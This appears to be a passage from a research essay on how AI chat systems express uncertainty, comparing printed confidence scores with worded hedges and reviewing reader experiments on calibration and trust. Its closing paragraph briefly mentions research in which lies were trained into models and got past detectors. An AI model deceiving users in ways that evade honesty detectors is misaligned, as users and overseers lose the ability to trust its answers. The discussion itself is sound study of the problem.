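Longer explanations made readers more confident. The data were 25 times more likely if long and short explanations affected confidence differently than if they didn't. But the extra text did not help them spot errors. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. A paragraph about Wyoming's ranching history would therefore probably make the wrong answer more convincing.

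The wording of the doubt strongly affected readers' estimates, which were lowest after "not sure" and highest after "sure" for all three models. The researchers then tested the effect of matching the wording to the readout. They set two cut-offs, assigned "not sure" to answers with low model confidence, "somewhat sure" to the middle range and "sure" to the rest, and kept only the estimates where the reader had happened to see the matching version. Readers' calibration and AUROC both improved in this subset, though they generally remained worse than the model's own. This analysis resembles Yona and colleagues' faithful uncertainty, but uses readers' estimates in place of a language model's judgment of the wording.

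UC Irvine (2025), announcing the results, said that the tools can be trained to provide explanations that help users gauge uncertainty, but the experiment did not train a model to hedge appropriately. It matched the wording to the confidence readout afterwards. This improved participants' estimates of whether the model was right, but not the accuracy of the answers they gave to the multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to someone who has no way of checking the alternatives. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, against 39% for the model on the same questions.

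The second experiment also shows why reader studies can't measure honesty. The researchers had prompted the model to write every "I am not sure," and readers still lowered their estimates. The experiment could establish whether the words misled people about the model's reliability, but sincere and scripted hedges with the same wording would have produced the same data.

### A printed score compared with doubt in the answer

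Warren and colleagues come closest to comparing the displayed and trained cases. Some participants saw a percentage below the answer (85% or 30%), others saw a "high" or "low" confidence label in one of two designs, and others saw wording such as a warning that few sources gave the same gardening instructions.

People rated the accuracy of answers on a five-point scale, giving an average of 3.77 to those marked as high confidence and 3.62 to those marked as low confidence. The gap did not differ significantly between the printed indicators and the worded one. Even the low-confidence answers averaged on the "accurate" side of the midpoint, which is surprising if people took a figure like 30% to mean that the answer was probably wrong.

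Eight chatbot users interviewed by Warren and colleagues interpreted confidence in different ways. Their explanations included the probability that the answer was right, the proportion of it that was accurate, and how closely it followed its source. One participant took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Participants also differed over who was expressing the confidence. One spoke of the system recognising its own accuracy, while another imagined an unnamed "they", apparently a company rather than a model, admitting that the answer couldn't be trusted but "we want to let you at least know we're trying".

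The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the worded version also showed icons for sources, and it expressed doubt about what sources agreed on, not about the model's own confidence. Second, participants only rated a screenshot and had no reason to act on the answer. Everyday chat records don't supply the missing evidence about how people use answers, because they leave users' private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out.

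Other experiments measured actions, though with one format at a time. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people decided whether to accept what an AI partner told them. When the researchers placed hedges in exactly the messages that were wrong, acceptance of those messages fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of correct messages fell only from 79% to 74%, which could be chance. No real predictor is that accurate, and when the system's own uncertainty triggered the hedges, acceptance of the errors it failed to flag rose from 56% to 62%. This rise may be noise, but it is also consistent with users learning to treat unhedged messages as safe.

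Printed uncertainty has had more varied effects. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared displays that marked individual tokens, relations between parts of the answer, or the output as a whole. Marking tokens made people agree with the AI more often. A single indicator for the whole output, the closest of the three to the displayed 18%, lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. Marking relations also lowered their confidence, and it led them to click fewer links and search the web less. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found that well-calibrated scores improved decisions by about 20% among 184 people solving logic puzzles. Printed numbers can therefore change what people do, at least in tasks they can work through themselves.

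None of these experiments compares how people act on a printed number with how they act on the same number in the model's sentence. The two formats have similarly small effects on ratings. The large drop in acceptance came from hedges in the messages, but those hedges were perfectly placed and the task was different, so it is too early to conclude that readers act on words and ignore numbers. For users, the displayed and trained cases may be more alike than the philosophical accounts suggest. The relayed case is even closer to the trained one, because its sentence is identical and no study of readers could distinguish the two.

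### Whether informing the user is enough

These results invite a practical argument. The user wants to know whether to rely on "Wyoming", and a calibrated number answers that question. Suppose that relying on a wrong answer would cost the user $L$, that checking costs $c$, and that a check always finds the right answer. If the probability that the answer is right is $p$, the user should check whenever

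$$c < (1-p)L$$

At $p = 0.18$, a check is worthwhile unless its burden exceeds 82% of the harm a mistake would cause. This threshold is the same whether the 0.18 comes from the model, a value head or a person. On this view, developers should test whether users end up well informed and leave the question of honesty to philosophers.

Almotahari considers a similar idea about knowledge in general. Perhaps people can learn from a sentence, whatever the speaker believes or intends, as long as some state that carries the information reliably causes the sentence. For example, an airport announcement informs passengers equally well whether an employee or a computer makes it.

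The airport makes one announcement, but the displayed case shows the user two conflicting messages. The sentence states that the answer is Wyoming, and the number indicates that this is probably wrong. The user has to work out that the number should override the sentence, and the experiments give reasons to doubt that most people will. Fluent explanations raise confidence without improving judgment, people attribute extra confidence to machines, and a low-confidence mark barely lowered the ratings in the largest study. A flat answer with a small number beside it may therefore be a poor way to inform people.

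Better design could plausibly solve this problem. Users might learn to read the score first, or the interface could hold back the answer until they had seen it. If that worked, displaying the score would give users what they need for the rodeo question. But when someone copies "Wyoming" into a guidebook, the score isn't copied with it, whereas a doubt written into the sentence is more likely to be. The low score also never enters the conversation, so it doesn't affect the model's later answers. If a user asks what else to see near the hall of fame, the model may recommend hotels in Cheyenne with no hint of doubt.

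The practical argument also covers only what someone has thought to measure. Users can't tell from a correctness score whether a model has misleadingly left something out or chosen a true statement to give a false impression. Developers could build a separate detector for each of these, but users would still depend on the model's own honesty wherever no detector existed or the detector failed, as happened with the lies that Cooney and colleagues trained into their models.
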